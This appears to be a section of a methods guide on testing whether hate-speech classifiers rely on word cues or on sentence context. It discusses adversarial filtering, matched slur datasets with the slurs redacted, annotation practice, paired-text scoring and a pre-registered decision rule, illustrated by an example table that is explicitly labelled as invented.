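Adversarial filtering automates the search for hard examples. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a widely used version called AFLite, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied it in detail. It works like this:

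1. Train a model on a small part of the data, then set that part aside. Use the model to turn every remaining example into a vector.
2. Split the remaining examples at random, train a linear classifier on one part and have it label the other. Repeat this with many different splits.
3. For each example, compute the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the examples with the highest shares, as long as they are above a set threshold.
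5. Repeat from step 2 until few examples are above the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a target size.

Le Bras and colleagues applied this to SNLI, with vectors from RoBERTa. The table shows accuracy before and after filtering.

| | Original SNLI | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa, second sentence only | 72.0% | 48.5% |
| Humans | 88.1% | 77.8% |

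RoBERTa still scored 88.3% when trained on a random sample of the same size, so the smaller training set explains little of its 30-point drop. But human accuracy fell by 10 points, so the filter had also selected examples that people disagree about. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove genuinely easy examples along with the biased ones.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered the test sets of four language tasks with each of 18 models in turn. Annotators agreed less on the remaining examples when the filtering model was stronger. The ranking of the tested models changed with the choice of filter, and nearly every model fell several places when the filter used the same pretrained model as it did.

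For hate speech, the filter should therefore use TF-IDF vectors instead of BERT's, so that it removes posts whose labels are predictable from words and doesn't target BERT's weaknesses. TF-IDF is still at a disadvantage, so this test also needs the second word baseline. The linear classifiers should learn only from training posts, as in Phang and colleagues' version, so that the test labels don't influence training.

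Filtering may not remove the obvious cues. Zhou and colleagues used AFLite to filter the Founta tweets down to a third. The correlation between containing a swear word and having a toxic label fell only from 0.67 to 0.60. RoBERTa trained on the filtered tweets wrongly flagged 68% of the harmless tweets with swear words, compared with 65% after ordinary training.

### Slurs used with and without hate

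Matched sampling is a more direct way to make a slur uninformative. The researcher collects equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts, all containing a slur.

The closest existing dataset is from Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020), in *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*. They collected Reddit comments containing one of three [SLUR]s from forums that support the targeted group, forums hostile to it and general forums. No author contributed more than five comments. Of the 39,811 comments in the final dataset, 52% use the [SLUR] in a derogatory way.

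In *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context*, Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2022) compared BERT with logistic regression on TF-IDF weights of runs of up to three words. The TF-IDF model was 80.0% accurate and BERT was 88.6% accurate. The last two columns show how often each model classified a comment as derogatory.

| Use of the [SLUR] | Comments | TF-IDF | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
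| Derogatory | 20,531 | 82.9% | 88.1% |
| Quoted, discussed or otherwise not derogatory | 16,729 | 22.5% | 10.3% |
| Same spelling, unrelated meaning | 1,998 | 16.7% | 6.3% |
| Reclaimed | 553 | 61.3% | 47.2% |

About 60% of BERT's lead comes from posts in the second row, in which the writer is often quoting the [SLUR] or objecting to it. We would expect sentence context to help with such posts.

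Even so, TF-IDF achieves 77% of BERT's gain over guessing, almost the same as on HateXplain. Having a slur in every comment doesn't remove the other word cues. One is which [SLUR] the comment contains. About 59% of the comments with the homophobic or the transphobic [SLUR] were derogatory, but only 38% of those with the racist one, so a program that used only this cue would be about 60% accurate. Another is the topic. Nearly all the comments in the third row contain the same [SLUR], which is also short for a car part, and a word counter can recognise talk about cars from the other words.

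A stricter test would balance hateful and harmless uses separately for each [SLUR] and within each forum. It would leave out unrelated meanings and add more reclaimed uses through a targeted search, since they make up only 1.4% of this dataset. Including a comment's forum in BERT's input reduced its false alarm rate on reclaimed uses from 47% to 40%. But the forum is conversation context, so experiments that include it need their own row in the results.

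### Checking the labels

People should label the test posts without seeing any model's predictions. If they recheck a hard subset, the researcher should mix in an equal number of easy posts so that they can't guess which posts a model got wrong. For the written pairs, a researcher can follow Röttger and colleagues and drop any text on which fewer than four of five annotators agree. Dropping disputed posts from the real data would make it unrealistically easy, so it is better to report results with and without them.

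The instructions should separate how the writer uses the slur from what a platform should do about it. The annotation guide in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) has categories such as quotation, discussion, sarcasm and recollection, and a separate question about whether a moderation system should flag the post. Models and annotators also need the same background information. Chance and Chang used two prompts, and only the one with definitions included an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the group.

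A language model is a poor substitute for human annotators here, because its own labels may depend on word cues. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) had Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, label forum comments that people had judged harmless. Given each forum's labelling question, the model flagged comments containing "you" 2.9 to 7.8 percentage points more often than comments without it. Part of that gap could reflect what the comments were about, but rewriting them in the third person lowered the flag rate by 3.7 to 8.1 points.

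### Scoring, training runs and the decision rule

A pair should count as right only if the model labels both texts correctly. A model that guesses at random gets 25% of pairs right, and one that ignores the difference between the texts gets none. Flagging both texts suggests that the model relies on the words they share, while flagging neither may just mean that the cut-off is too high. To check for a cut-off problem, the researcher can report how often the model scores the hateful text higher than the other one.

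A model whose training involves randomness needs several training runs. Across five runs, RoBERTa's scores on HateCheck's neutral statements had a standard deviation of 17 points. The standard error of an average over k runs is the standard deviation divided by √k, so averaging five runs leaves a standard error of 7.6 points, and reducing it to 3 points would take about 32 runs. Ten runs may well be enough for models with more training data.

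The researcher should write down the decision rule before seeing any results, because the conclusion can depend on the threshold, as it did in the profanity test by Zhang and colleagues. A workable rule starts with the smallest gain that would matter, say 3 points between steps 6 and 7. Word order matters on that dataset if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 3 points, and doesn't matter much if the whole interval is below 3. Otherwise the result is undecided, and the researcher needs more test posts. The interval should come from a paired comparison and include the variation between training runs.

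### A worked example

Suppose a researcher runs the series on 2,000 ordinary posts, 1,000 matched posts that all contain a [SLUR], and 400 pairs of texts with the same words. These invented results are averages over ten training runs.

| Step | Ordinary posts, accuracy | Matched posts, accuracy | Pairs with both texts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commonest class | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| 2. Slur list | 72% | 50% | 0% |
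| 3. Single-word TF-IDF | 82% | 66% | 0% |
| 4. Word pairs and characters | 84% | 69% | 12% |
| 5. Averaged word vectors | 85% | 71% | 12% |
| 6. Contextual model, shuffled text | 87% | 76% | 0% |
| 7. Contextual model, normal text | 88% | 83% | 58% |

On the ordinary posts, the full model leads single-word TF-IDF by 6 points. Only 1 of those points comes from word order, and the other 5 come from spelling, short phrases, word knowledge and combinations of words. If the interval for the word-order effect runs from −0.5 to 2.5 points, then under the rule, word order doesn't matter much on these posts.

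The result is different on the matched posts, where the model leads TF-IDF by 17 points and 7 of those points come from word order. The interval for those 7 points runs from 4 to 10, so by the rule, word order matters. The model therefore uses sentence context, but this barely raises its score on the ordinary benchmark.

The model labels both the hateful and the non-hateful text correctly in 58% of pairs, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Suppose it flags both texts in 31% of pairs, neither in 7%, and only the non-hateful one in 4%. If the hateful text still gets the higher score in 85% of all pairs, the model's scores distinguish the two texts more often than its labels do, and a better cut-off might fix some of the errors.

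If the model still got 58% of the pairs right but gained nothing from word order on the matched posts, it would be able to use word order, but those posts would seldom require it. If it gained nothing there and also flagged both texts in nearly every pair, that would be good evidence that it relies on word cues. Near-perfect results on the pairs with no gain on the matched posts could also mean that the model had seen similar sentences in training. Testing it on new constructions would help to check this.
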